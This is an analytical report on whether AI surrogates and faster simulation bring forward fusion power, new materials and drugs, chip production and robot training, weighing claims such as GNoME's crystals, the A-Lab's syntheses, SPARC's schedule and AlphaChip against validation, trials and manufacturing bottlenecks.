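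The training data took 200,000 runs of up to ten minutes each. That is up to 33,000 chip-hours, as much as about 2,800 of the old 12-hour searches. But the surrogate also makes harder searches possible, including one that needed 72 turbulence predictions per step, which would take up to 12 chip-hours with GX. If such a search has 300 steps, the surrogate would save as much computing as the training runs used after about ten searches.

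Churchill and colleagues first searched for stellarator shapes that lose less heat at a fixed temperature gradient, which is how steeply the temperature rises towards the centre. This cut the predicted heat loss by 25% to 50%, but the temperature calculation showed hardly any improvement, because in a real stellarator the gradient rises only to a critical value, beyond which turbulence grows sharply and carries the extra heat away. The team then ran a harder search for shapes with a higher critical gradient and raised it by 35% to 70%.

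They also had OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, set up a search for better optimiser settings, which completed 758 optimisations in about 72 hours on four chips. The top-scoring design was an error, because the surrogate predicted almost no turbulence at two places in the plasma, however steep the gradient became. The surrogate averages the predictions of 100 networks, which disagreed widely at those two places, probably because the shape was unlike anything in the training data. The design also failed a basic check on its magnetic field. Because the search created new designs from high-scoring ones, the error also led later generations in the wrong direction. The best design that passed the checks had a predicted core temperature 44% above the starting design's.

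Even that figure is for a simplified plasma. The GX runs left out much of the electrons' behaviour, which can strengthen or suppress the turbulence. Churchill and colleagues estimate that regenerating the whole dataset with realistic electrons and a wider range of conditions could take 200 million node-hours on the largest supercomputers. A machine with 10,000 nodes would have to run nothing else for more than two years.

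### Fast particles in ITER

ITER is a very large tokamak that seven international partners are building in France. Its goal is a Q of at least 10 for 300 to 500 seconds. To reach it, ITER needs a *burning plasma*, one that fusion itself keeps hot. Each fusion reaction produces a fast helium nucleus, or alpha particle, which heats the plasma as it slows down. According to Ghai and colleagues, ITER has to hold on to about two thirds of these particles. But fast particles can set off waves in the plasma that throw them out before they have given up their energy, sometimes damaging the wall.

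The solver that Ghai and colleagues used took 158 hours on 16 chips to produce 11 profiles of these losses from the centre of the plasma to its edge. One of their surrogates reproduced all 11 in 2.97 seconds, about 190,000 times faster, and the other, a neural network, took 0.19 seconds, about 3 million times faster. The average error was 7% to 9% on profiles held back from training.

This test was fairly easy because the four held-back profiles came from the same two simulations as the 16 training profiles, and both simulations covered a single way of operating ITER. The surrogates were also not trained on violent bursts, in which many particles escape at once. Ghai and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and plan to add more operating conditions.

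Nobody can yet fully validate the solver either, because no magnetic machine has produced a burning plasma with net energy. Researchers have checked the solver against the Joint European Torus (JET), a British tokamak that used the same fuel, but JET's record Q was only about 0.67. Alpha particles carry a fifth of the energy from each reaction, so if they all stay in the plasma,

share of heating from alpha particles = Q ÷ (Q + 5)

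That share is about 12% at JET's record and 67% at ITER's target. A solver that is accurate at 12% may still be accurate at 67%, but the waves it has to predict depend on the fast particles, and ITER will have many more of those particles. The 7% to 9% error does not include the solver's own error, which is unknown.

ITER will not settle the matter soon. In 2021 it planned to begin using tritium in 2035, but in 2024 its managers proposed delaying that to 2039. Ghai and colleagues also intend to build surrogates for existing tokamaks, where they can compare predictions with measurements, but those comparisons will not test the surrogates on a burning plasma.

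### Ten years from failure to ignition

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California shows what can happen when a fusion experiment goes beyond the range in which anyone has validated the codes. Instead of magnets, it uses lasers, which heat the inside of a small metal cylinder and fill it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a fuel capsule and drive the rest inwards, until the centre is hot and dense enough to start burning the surrounding fuel, which physicists call ignition.

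Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, spent 2010 to 2012 trying to ignite a fuel capsule. Its simulation codes, which had matched many experiments on smaller lasers, predicted that the capsules would ignite and release several times the energy of the laser pulse. But the best shots released only a few thousand joules from pulses of more than 1.5 million joules. The pressure at the capsule's centre was only a third to a half of what ignition required.

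The implosions were lopsided, and capsule material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Even the very thin plastic film that held the capsule in place did more damage than the designers had expected. Later simulations that included these imperfections in detail reproduced much of the shortfall. Faster computing might therefore have helped, since designers had simplified their models partly to reduce computing time. But they also had to know which details mattered, and they learned much of that from the failed shots.

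Livermore spent the next decade changing its capsules and laser pulses and comparing each shot with its models. In August 2021 a shot released about 1.3 megajoules, and attempts to repeat it fell well short. In September 2022 the team tried a more powerful pulse, but the implosion was lopsided again and released about 1.2 megajoules. They made the implosion more symmetrical, and on 5 December 2022 a capsule released 3.15 megajoules from a 2.05-megajoule laser pulse, a Q of about 1.5.

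Before that shot, Livermore researchers used simulations, machine learning and data from earlier shots to estimate the chance of ignition, which they put above 70%. The shot achieved ignition, but a single success can't show that their probabilities are reliable. They were also predicting the effect of a modest change from earlier shots, whereas in 2010 the nearest data came from much smaller lasers.

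*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino et al., 2025) credits ignition to alternating between measurement and modelling. It adds that progress now depends partly on how quickly researchers can use simulations to choose the next experiment. Faster simulation could therefore help, as long as the experiments continue.

Shachar and colleagues' own system of AI agents designs capsules using a surrogate model trained on about 3,000 simulations. A simulation takes about five minutes, while a surrogate of this kind takes about two microseconds. The agents tried 20 designs in each of nine rounds, and all 20 in the last round passed the threshold for ignition. The simulation codes used in 2010 also predicted that Livermore's designs would pass it. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' designs would need calibration and validation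 against experiments.

### SPARC's digital twin

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company founded by former MIT researchers in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. SPARC is meant to show that a compact tokamak can exceed a Q of 1, so that CFS can build a power station called ARC. SPARC itself will not generate electricity.

In January 2026 CFS announced that it was making a digital twin of SPARC with NVIDIA and the engineering company Siemens. CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the twin would "compress years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization" (*CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin*, Nuclear News, 2026). CFS wants to use it to run simulations, test ideas and quickly compare SPARC's results with the predictions.

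When Mumgaard said this, SPARC had not yet run, so CFS had no data from its plasma to update the twin. CFS could add design files and measurements from finished parts, which may help with assembly. But until SPARC supplies plasma data, the plasma part of the twin is an ordinary simulation based on the physics of other tokamaks.

Mumgaard's claim is easier to believe for the period after SPARC starts. Shankland (2026) explains in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that there is more than one way to reach a Q of 1. CFS could run the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla and keep the plasma in a fairly calm state, or use a weaker field with a higher-pressure plasma that is hotter at the edge. A good model could compare hundreds of versions of each approach overnight, and the operators would try only the best few. Shankland, who works for CFS, still expects the early pulses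 to show which approach is best.

Fast models can also help control the plasma during a pulse, while slow solvers take too long. Chen and colleagues describe networks at DIII-D, an American tokamak, that reconstruct the plasma's state in under 8 milliseconds. One common instability gives only about 8 milliseconds' warning, barely enough for the control system to respond. If such networks prevent failed pulses at SPARC, they could save machine time, though CFS would need SPARC data to adapt them.

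There are certainly years of experimentation for simulation to save. JET and an American tokamak, TFTR, each ran for ten years on ordinary hydrogen and deuterium before using tritium. Daniel Jassby, a retired fusion physicist, argued in Physics Today's *Investors flock to MIT fusion spinoff* (2021) that even if CFS halved this period, it was unlikely to use tritium before 2032. CFS hopes to reach both first plasma and net energy in 2027.

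If SPARC succeeds, simulation will be only part of the reason. Its operators can draw on decades of experiments on tokamaks, including JET and TFTR. CFS also designed SPARC for a Q above 10 but needs only 1 for its first goal, which leaves a large margin. The older machines were built for research, so their operators had less reason to hurry, especially as tritium makes a machine radioactive and harder to modify. CFS has not published how many experiments it expects the twin to replace, so nobody can yet check Mumgaard's figure.

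### SPARC's schedule

SPARC's target for net energy has moved from 2025 to 2027, as the table shows. The 2023 entry comes from EnergyTech's *MIT Spinoff focuses on Fusion Energy Future with new Campus* (2023). The August 2025 entry comes from a summary of news reports, Particle.news' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises $863 Million From Google, Nvidia and Others*. The January 2026 entry combines Nuclear News with Blum (2026), *Fusion power nearly ready for prime time as Commonwealth builds first pilot*. The final completion figure is Mumgaard's, from Trabish (2026), *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*.

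| Date | Progress | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | magnet research beginning | net energy in 2025 |
| December 2021 | full-scale prototype magnet tested | net energy in 2025 |
| February 2023 | SPARC under construction | operation in 2025, net energy soon after |
| August 2025 | about 65% complete | operation in 2026, net energy in 2027 |
| January 2026 | first of 18 main magnets in place | first plasma and net energy in 2027 |
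| August 2026 | about 80% complete, 13 main magnets tested | operation "in coming months" |

Outside physicists doubted the magnets most, but CFS tested the prototype on schedule in 2021. The delay came afterwards, while CFS was building SPARC. In 2021 it expected to reach net energy in about four years, but by 2026 it had extended that estimate to about six years from 2021.

The 2027 target is tight. SPARC went from 65% to 80% complete in a year, and at that pace the last 20% would take until the end of 2027. That estimate is rough because the percentage doesn't show which jobs are left. When CFS's *Our SPARC fusion facility is now about 75% done* appeared, only two of the 18 main magnets were in the hall. Much of the earlier progress was on buildings and on equipment around the tokamak, and the remaining work includes assembling the tokamak itself.

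The next table sorts the remaining work on SPARC and ARC. Modern Power Systems' *Assembly of SPARC tokamak underway* sets out the assembly steps.

| Kind of work | SPARC | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | test the last magnets, fit them around the vacuum vessel, add the central magnet, seal the outer casing | build the entire plant |
| Commissioning | cool and power the magnets, make a first plasma, raise the power in steps until Q exceeds 1 | do the same, then run reliably for long periods |
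| Materials testing | fairly little, because high-power pulses last about ten seconds | show that the walls survive years of neutrons and that the plant can make its own tritium |
| Licensing | meet radiation-safety rules for using tritium | obtain an operating licence and permission to connect to the grid |

Faster plasma simulation will do little to speed up SPARC's construction. Siemens' software may help CFS run its factory more efficiently, but CFS still has to make, test and install each main magnet. The digital twin could save the most time during commissioning, because that stage is largely a matter of trying settings and studying the results.

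Materials are harder to simulate usefully. Neutrons from the plasma gradually knock atoms in the walls out of place, and no existing facility can expose samples for years to fusion neutrons as intense as those in a power station. Simulations of wall damage therefore have the same validation problem as Ghai and colleagues' solver, and SPARC's short pulses will provide only limited data. Licensing depends mainly on regulators. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like conventional nuclear reactors, which should shorten licensing without any simulation.

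CFS's date for ARC has moved much less than its date for SPARC. In 2018 the plan was to have a fusion plant on the grid within 15 years, or by 2033 (The Tech, 2018). CFS still expects to connect ARC, a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia, in the early 2030s. To meet the 2033 date, it now has at most six years to get from net energy to the grid, compared with up to eight in the original plan. Mumgaard told Blum that he expects the twin to speed up ARC's development.

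Simulation could bring fusion power forward most by making an entire test machine unnecessary. CFS plans to go straight from SPARC to a power station, ARC, which in the 2018 plan was about twice SPARC's diameter. If ARC's plasma behaves differently from SPARC's, CFS may have to rebuild much of the plant or build another test machine first. That could take years, since SPARC itself will have taken nine years from announcement to net energy even if it meets its 2027 target. A model corrected with SPARC's results could save several of those years by revealing the problem while ARC is still a design. But CFS can't make those corrections until SPARC has run at high power, so a further delay to SPARC would also delay the simulations that ARC needs most.

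## Do computer-screened materials and drugs reach use sooner?

A battery maker or a drug company can choose from millions of possible compounds, nearly all of them useless for its purpose, so it uses simulation to decide which few to make and test in a laboratory. AI has made this screening extremely fast. Whether that brings a material or drug into use sooner depends on how often the screening is right, and on how much work remains after the laboratory finds a good compound.

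### How many physical tests a filter saves

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and a filter passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. From 100,000 candidates, it passes 80 good ones and 4,995 bad ones, so only about 1 in 63 of those it passes is good. The filter judges about 95% of candidates correctly, but its list still consists almost entirely of mistakes, because there were so many more bad candidates to begin with. It is very useful all the same. The laboratory can now expect to find a good candidate every 63 tests instead of every 1,000. In general,

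tests per good candidate = 1 + (share of bad ones passed ÷ share of good ones passed) × (bad candidates ÷ good candidates)

| Filter | Good ones passed, of 100 | Bad ones passed, of 99,900 | Tests per good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99,900 | 1,000 |
| Passes 80% of good, 5% of bad | 80 | 4,995 | about 63 |
| Passes 80% of good, 1% of bad | 80 | 999 | about 13.5 |
| Passes 20% of good, 0.1% of bad | 20 | 100 | about 6 |

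Cutting the share of bad candidates that pass the screen from 5% to 1% would reduce the work to about 13.5 tests for each good candidate found. Catching every good candidate while still passing 5% of the bad ones would help much less, as each find would still take 51 tests.

Running the same filter faster changes none of these figures. A company that screens ten times as many candidates gets a list ten times as long, and its laboratory still needs 63 tests per find. Speed helps if the company uses it to select more strictly. The filter in the last row misses four fifths of the good candidates, but a pool four times as large makes up for the extra losses, and each find takes only six tests. This works only if the highest-scoring candidates are in fact the best. As with the top-ranked car shapes, some candidates will score well only because the filter overestimated them.

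### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME is the best-known system for screening materials. It searches for stable crystals, meaning those that could not lower their energy by breaking down into other compounds. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) trained a graph network to predict each candidate's energy. They checked the promising candidates with a solver based on density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method, and added the results to the training data. Over six rounds, the share of the network's picks that the solver confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. In earlier searches, the share was about 1%.

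The search produced 2.2 million crystals that looked stable compared with those already in the databases, and 381,000 of them remained stable when also compared with each other. Google called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* reports. But the 80% measures only how well GNoME agreed with the solver. It means GNoME saved many solver runs, but it doesn't show whether chemists could make the crystals or would want to.

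GNoME's predictions include 736 crystals that match ones other researchers had already made. These matches are good evidence that the method can predict real compounds, but they don't show that GNoME saved anyone time, because the researchers made the crystals without its help.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), looked for entries in GNoME's database that were new, believable and useful, and found little evidence that any were all three. They picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with a matching structure for each. Over 41,000 entries, about 11% of the database, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, and a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium. Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the methods were promising, and were impressed that GNoME had found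 a new composition within one complicated family of alloys.

Their most serious objection concerns *disorder*. Terbium and samarium atoms are so similar that in a real crystal they would almost certainly occupy the same kinds of site at random. The solver calculates energies at absolute zero, where it can always find an ordered arrangement with each element in its own place. GNoME then lists that arrangement as a new compound, but a chemist who tried to make it would get a disordered version of a known one.

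Later work suggests that this affects most of the database. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) estimates that 80% to 84% of GNoME's entries would be disordered, compared with 25% to 31% in the Materials Project, an older public database. In *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026), researchers checked more directly by swapping similar atoms in 23 GNoME crystals and recalculating the energy. In 18 of them, the difference was so small that the atoms would mix below room temperature, which was true of none of the ten real crystals they tested. The 23 came from entries that had already failed another check, so they overstate how common the problem is. These errors come from the solver, so a better surrogate trained on the same solver would reproduce them.

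### The A-Lab's 17 days

A faster filter gives the laboratory more candidates to test, and robots may be able to work through them. The A-Lab in Berkeley mixes and heats powders, measures the products with X-rays, and uses software to decide whether it has made the intended compound and what recipe to try next. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, or about 3.4 targets a day. At that pace, a laboratory that had to try 63 candidates per find would need nearly three weeks for each find. With the better filter, it would need four days.

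Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was new. They thought the software had misread most of the X-ray patterns, and that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the patterns for the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and calling four inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%.

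The critics were largely right about novelty. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) examines 35 of the A-Lab's compounds and finds that researchers had already reported disordered versions of 22 of them. The robots' speed is still an achievement, and a 63% success rate is high even for known compounds. But the laboratory could make powders faster than anyone could reliably identify them, so analysis had become the bottleneck.

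### Predicted materials that laboratories have made

Some newer filters also estimate whether a chemist could make a crystal. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, scored crystals from GNoME and two other databases this way, predicted recipes for 16 targets, and made 7 of them. All the experiments took three days. An, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, took 894 materials that an earlier study had called stable and applied stricter tests, including whether the crystal would hold together when its atoms vibrate; 109 passed. A laboratory that trusts this filter can skip 785 attempts, but that helps less if it could have made many of those materials.

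Screening is far ahead of testing for superconductors, which carry current without resistance when cold enough. Zhao (2026) reports in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* that Chinese researchers built an AI agent, ElementsClaw, that screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours on one chip and picked out 68,000 possible superconductors. The main database of known superconductors took decades to reach about 2,000. The team made four of the predicted materials and confirmed that all four superconduct.

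At the A-Lab's pace, making the other candidates would take about 55 years. Many would probably fail, because if the agent wrongly passed 1% of the crystals it screened, about 24,000 of the 68,000 candidates would be mistakes. A success rate can't be calculated from the four successes because Zhao does not report how many others the team tried.

None of the four superconductors is a breakthrough, since the best works only below 6.5 K (about −267 °C), while the niobium-titanium wire in hospital scanners works up to about 9 K. Another team, which includes Aalto University in Finland, used AI and then detailed calculations to find two more superconductors, and confirmed both in the laboratory. Zhu and Xu (2026), in *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体*, report that the team hopes to extend the method to billions of candidates and so get closer to a superconductor that works at room temperature. That could work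 if such a material exists and the filter can identify it. But the filter was trained on superconductors that need extreme cold, and a room-temperature one may be quite unlike them.

Identifying what a laboratory has made also remains difficult. Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates new crystals instead of filtering a list, was showcased with a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. According to a later analysis described in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), the compound belongs to a known family of disordered compounds.

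### Did the Materials Genome Initiative halve the time to use?

In 2011, well before these models existed, the US government launched the Materials Genome Initiative. It aimed to take new materials from discovery through manufacturing to use twice as fast and for half the money, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Fall Bridge on the Materials Genome Initiative* (2025). The White House paper that announced the initiative put the usual time from first research to first use at 10 to 20 years. By June 2014 the government had invested over $250 million, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *The Materials Genome Initiative* (2014).

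There is no good evidence that the Materials Genome Initiative met its aim of deploying materials twice as fast. The National Academies' *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023), which reviews the National Science Foundation's part in the initiative, still describes that as a goal to reach. It does report a "palpable" cultural shift in how researchers work. The National Academy of Engineering also cites individual successes, in which alloys for a US Navy aircraft and for coins took a fraction of the traditional time to develop. These are only a few cases, and may be the initiative's best, so they don't show how much time it saved on average.

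Enough time has passed to look for an effect. If the initiative had halved a 15-year development time, materials that researchers began work on in 2012 would have reached use around 2020. But measuring the effect would require comparing similar materials from before and after 2011, because a new coin alloy needs far less testing than a new jet engine alloy.

Screening mainly shortens discovery, the first stage of bringing a material or drug into use. For materials, the National Academy of Engineering lists six more stages: development, improving the material's properties, fitting it into a product, certification, manufacturing and deployment. If the whole path took 15 years and discovery took two of them, making discovery instant with AI would still leave 13 years, so the material would reach use only about 1.15 times as fast.

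Scale-up is slow because a process that makes a gram of good powder may fail to make a tonne of it. A large furnace heats its contents less evenly, industrial ingredients contain more impurities, and the factory may have to order new equipment. Qualification is slow because users need to know that the material will last. Directly testing whether an alloy can survive 10,000 hours in a hot engine takes nearly 14 months in a furnace. Testing many samples side by side doesn't make them age faster. Engineers can speed up the damage by raising the temperature, but they can extrapolate from the results only if they already know how the damage depends on temperature. A simulation that reliably predicted ageing could save far more time here than a faster search for candidates.

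GM's new battery shows the same imbalance, with one month from pack concept to approval and then a wait until 2028 for volume production.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT disavowed a widely reported paper that seemed to show AI speeding up a company's materials research from discovery to product. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote in the November 2024 paper that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large US company discover 44% more materials, file 39% more patents and produce 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, say they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The paper is therefore not evidence for or against AI, and neither are forecasts that rely on its figures.

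### Finding a drug and testing it in people

A drug project usually begins with a target, such as a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists then look for a candidate, a molecule that acts on the target and is promising enough to prepare for human trials. AI has made this stage faster, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has largely solved one narrow part of it, predicting the shapes of proteins.

Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, describes in *AI Meets IPF* how it has used its software to shorten this work. It usually reports an average of 12 to 18 months from starting a project to choosing a candidate, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. If the company's comparison is right, AI saves one to three years per drug, much more than in most of the car and aircraft examples.

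The trials take longer than that. The figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), via AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Trial phase | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| Phase 2: signs that it works | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
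| Phase 3: proof in a larger group | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Together the phases take roughly two to seven years, not counting the gaps between them or the FDA's review. Multiplying the shares gives about 6% to 7%, so one in every 14 to 17 drugs that enter Phase 1 gets through Phase 3. Drugs that enter Phase 1 have already passed the filters that chemists could apply in software, test tubes and animals.

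Insilico's rentosertib is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI found both the target and the molecule. It is designed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. BioWorld reported the drug's move into Phase 2 in July 2023. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that the trial had 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

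Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that Phase 3 of rentosertib began in July 2026. The trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. Even if every patient had joined on the first day, it could not finish before July 2027, four years after Phase 2 began. Those four years are longer than the most time AI could have saved in finding the candidate.

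Insilico did shorten the trials by choosing to skip Phase 2b, a larger trial that companies often run to settle the dose, and go straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This saves time if the drug works at the chosen dose, but if the dose is wrong, Insilico would now discover that in a bigger and longer trial.

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. According to AIAIAI.FYI, whether it counts is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered". Other AI candidates have failed in Phases 1 and 2. Because most conventional candidates also fail, and there have been too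 few large trials of AI candidates, the results so far don't show whether AI selects candidates well or badly.

If AI did choose better candidates, it could bring a treatment forward without shortening any trial. Suppose a company tests drugs for one disease one after another, and each failure in Phase 2 delays it by two years. With a pass rate of one in three, it can expect two failures before its first success, a delay of four years. With a pass rate of one in two, it can expect one failure and a delay of two years. The higher pass rate would save two years, as much as cutting the search for a candidate from three years to one, and the company would pay for one fewer failed trial.

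## Does faster simulation speed up chips, robots and AI research?

A speed-up in chips, robotics or AI research might also bring later technologies forward. Faster chips let AI companies train better models, which may help to design the next chips. Capable robots could run laboratories, and AI research improves AI directly. A better battery, by contrast, does little to help engineers design the next one. The slowest step for a chip is usually checking the design, and for a robot it is trying things out on real hardware. In AI research, people disagree about whether human supervision or computing power is now the limit.

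### From a chip's design to production

Before manufacture, engineers simulate chips more thoroughly than almost any other product. A digital circuit handles only ones and zeros, so a program can calculate exactly what each part of the design should do at every tick of the chip's clock. Heat and signal delays still need approximate physical simulations, like those used for cars.

A chip project has four main stages. In design, engineers write code that describes what the circuits must do, and software helps them turn it into a layout of transistors and wires. In verification, they simulate the circuits to look for errors. (Verification here means checking that a design meets its specification, which is broader than checking that a program solves its equations.) In fabrication, a factory prints the layout onto silicon, layer by layer. In bring-up, engineers switch on the first samples and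 run real software on them.

| Stage | Rough duration for an advanced chip |
|---|---|
| Design and verification | 18 to 31 months |
| Manufacture of first samples | 5 to 6 months |
| Bring-up, corrections and preparation for volume production | 12 to 18 months |

These figures combine two sources. According to an interview on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, a chip takes two to three years to go from concept to first samples, and another 12 to 18 months to reach production. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, estimated in 2021 that an advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the factory and that packaging and testing take about six more weeks. The first row is the time to first samples minus the factory time.

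A chip project that started today would therefore reach production between late 2029 and mid-2031. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey, finds that verification takes roughly half of project time. If that means half of the time in the first row, making verification instant would save 9 to 15 months and make the whole cycle 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The real saving would probably be smaller, because engineers verify some parts of a chip while they are still designing others.

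### Why the first version rarely works

A chip has *first-silicon success* if its first manufactured version can go into production. Otherwise engineers must correct the design and send it back to the factory, which is called a respin. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the first-silicon success rate has fallen to 5%. The earlier figures below come from Siemens' *Part 12*, on the 2022 survey, and from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

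| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Historical norm | about 30% | about two thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

The safest comparison is between 2024 and 2026, because Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024. Even that comparison is rough, since only 320 of the 604 participants in 2026 worked on chips with a fixed design, and 5% of 320 is 16 people. Many participants also worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens sells verification software, so it has an interest in customers worrying about failure. Still, the sample alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

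Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist behind the survey, does not think a single cause explains the fall. Modern chips combine many processors with their own software and with safety and security functions. According to Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), each part can pass every check, and the software can even start up on a simulated chip, yet the finished product can still fail when the parts interact under real conditions. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* adds that the 2024 drop was especially large at companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as carmakers and cloud providers.

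Engineers also can't simulate a chip for very long. In April, Siemens (2026) announced that it and NVIDIA had run trillions of clock cycles of an unmade chip within days, using special hardware that imitates the design. Ordinary simulation software would be far slower. But a finished chip running at two billion cycles a second completes a trillion cycles in just over eight minutes. Within an hour or so of being switched on, the first samples may have run more cycles than the design ever did in simulation, and they can reveal faults that take that long to appear.

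Raising first-silicon success from 5% back to the historical norm of 30% would save an average of only about six weeks on a project of three to four and a half years. A full respin takes five or six months in the factory, and a quarter of projects would avoid at least one, but 70% would still need one or more. The saving would be larger if better simulation also prevented second and third respins.

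### AI in chip design

Most verification teams already use AI. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants use it beyond trials, mostly to find the causes of errors and to write tests, but only 9.0% use it broadly across the verification process. Participants report better productivity and faster debugging, and their main obstacles are connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results. First-silicon success has fallen despite the widespread use of AI, although it might have fallen further without it.

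AI surrogates are also speeding up the physical side of chip design. *Simulation gets faster with Vinci4D’s physics-driven AI* (Albertson, 2026) reports claims by Vinci, a start-up that works with the chipmaker AMD. Vinci says its simulations run up to 1,000 times faster than conventional ones and that engineers can simulate a design change within a day instead of two weeks. That would shorten the wait by a factor of about 14, much less than the speed-up in the simulations themselves. Albertson gives no figures for how much sooner a chip reaches customers.

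The best-known dispute over AI in chip design concerns AlphaChip, a Google system that decides where to place large blocks of circuitry. Placement matters because long wires make a chip slower and waste power. AlphaChip places blocks one at a time, receives a score based mainly on estimated wire length and crowding, and learns to place them better. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Google researchers reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those engineers spent months on.

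Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's system as closely as they could. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found that a commercial tool and a much older search method usually produced better layouts. Google researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had skipped the essential step of training the system on earlier chips and had given it far less computing power. Igor Markov, who worked for the chip-software company Synopsys, argued that Google's original comparisons were too weak and that outsiders could not check them on Google's own chips.

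Google says it has used AlphaChip on several generations of its AI chips. For one of them, Trillium, it says AlphaChip placed 25 blocks, with wires about 6% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. AlphaChip is probably useful to Google, since a company is unlikely to keep using a tool that makes its most important chips worse. But Google's continued use doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, and only Google can run that comparison on those designs.

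The dispute affects the method's reputation more than it affects chip schedules. Even if placement takes three months of the critical path and AlphaChip does it in a day, the chip reaches production only 6% to 8% sooner. Google could instead use those months to try more layouts, as other companies have done with faster simulation, and get a better chip on the original date.

### Training a robot in a simulator

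A robot needs a controller, now often a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Training one by trial and error on a real robot is slow, and a robot that falls over hundreds of times will break. A simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once. Each copy gains points for walking as instructed and loses points for falling, and the training program adjusts the network to raise the score.

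In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues used simulation to train walking controllers for two types of humanoid robot in about 15 minutes on one graphics card, then ran them on the real robots. At that speed, an engineer who dislikes the way a robot walks can change the scoring and try a new controller shortly afterwards.

The simulator never matches the real robot exactly. Its floor may have slightly too much grip, or a motor may respond a few thousandths of a second sooner than the real one. A controller trained in a single simulated world can depend on such details and then fail on hardware. The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which the training program varies the simulated physics from one attempt to the next. In one attempt the robot walks on ice, in another it has a heavy left leg, and in a third its motors are slow.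 A controller that works across all these variations is more likely to work on the real robot, which is in effect one more variation.

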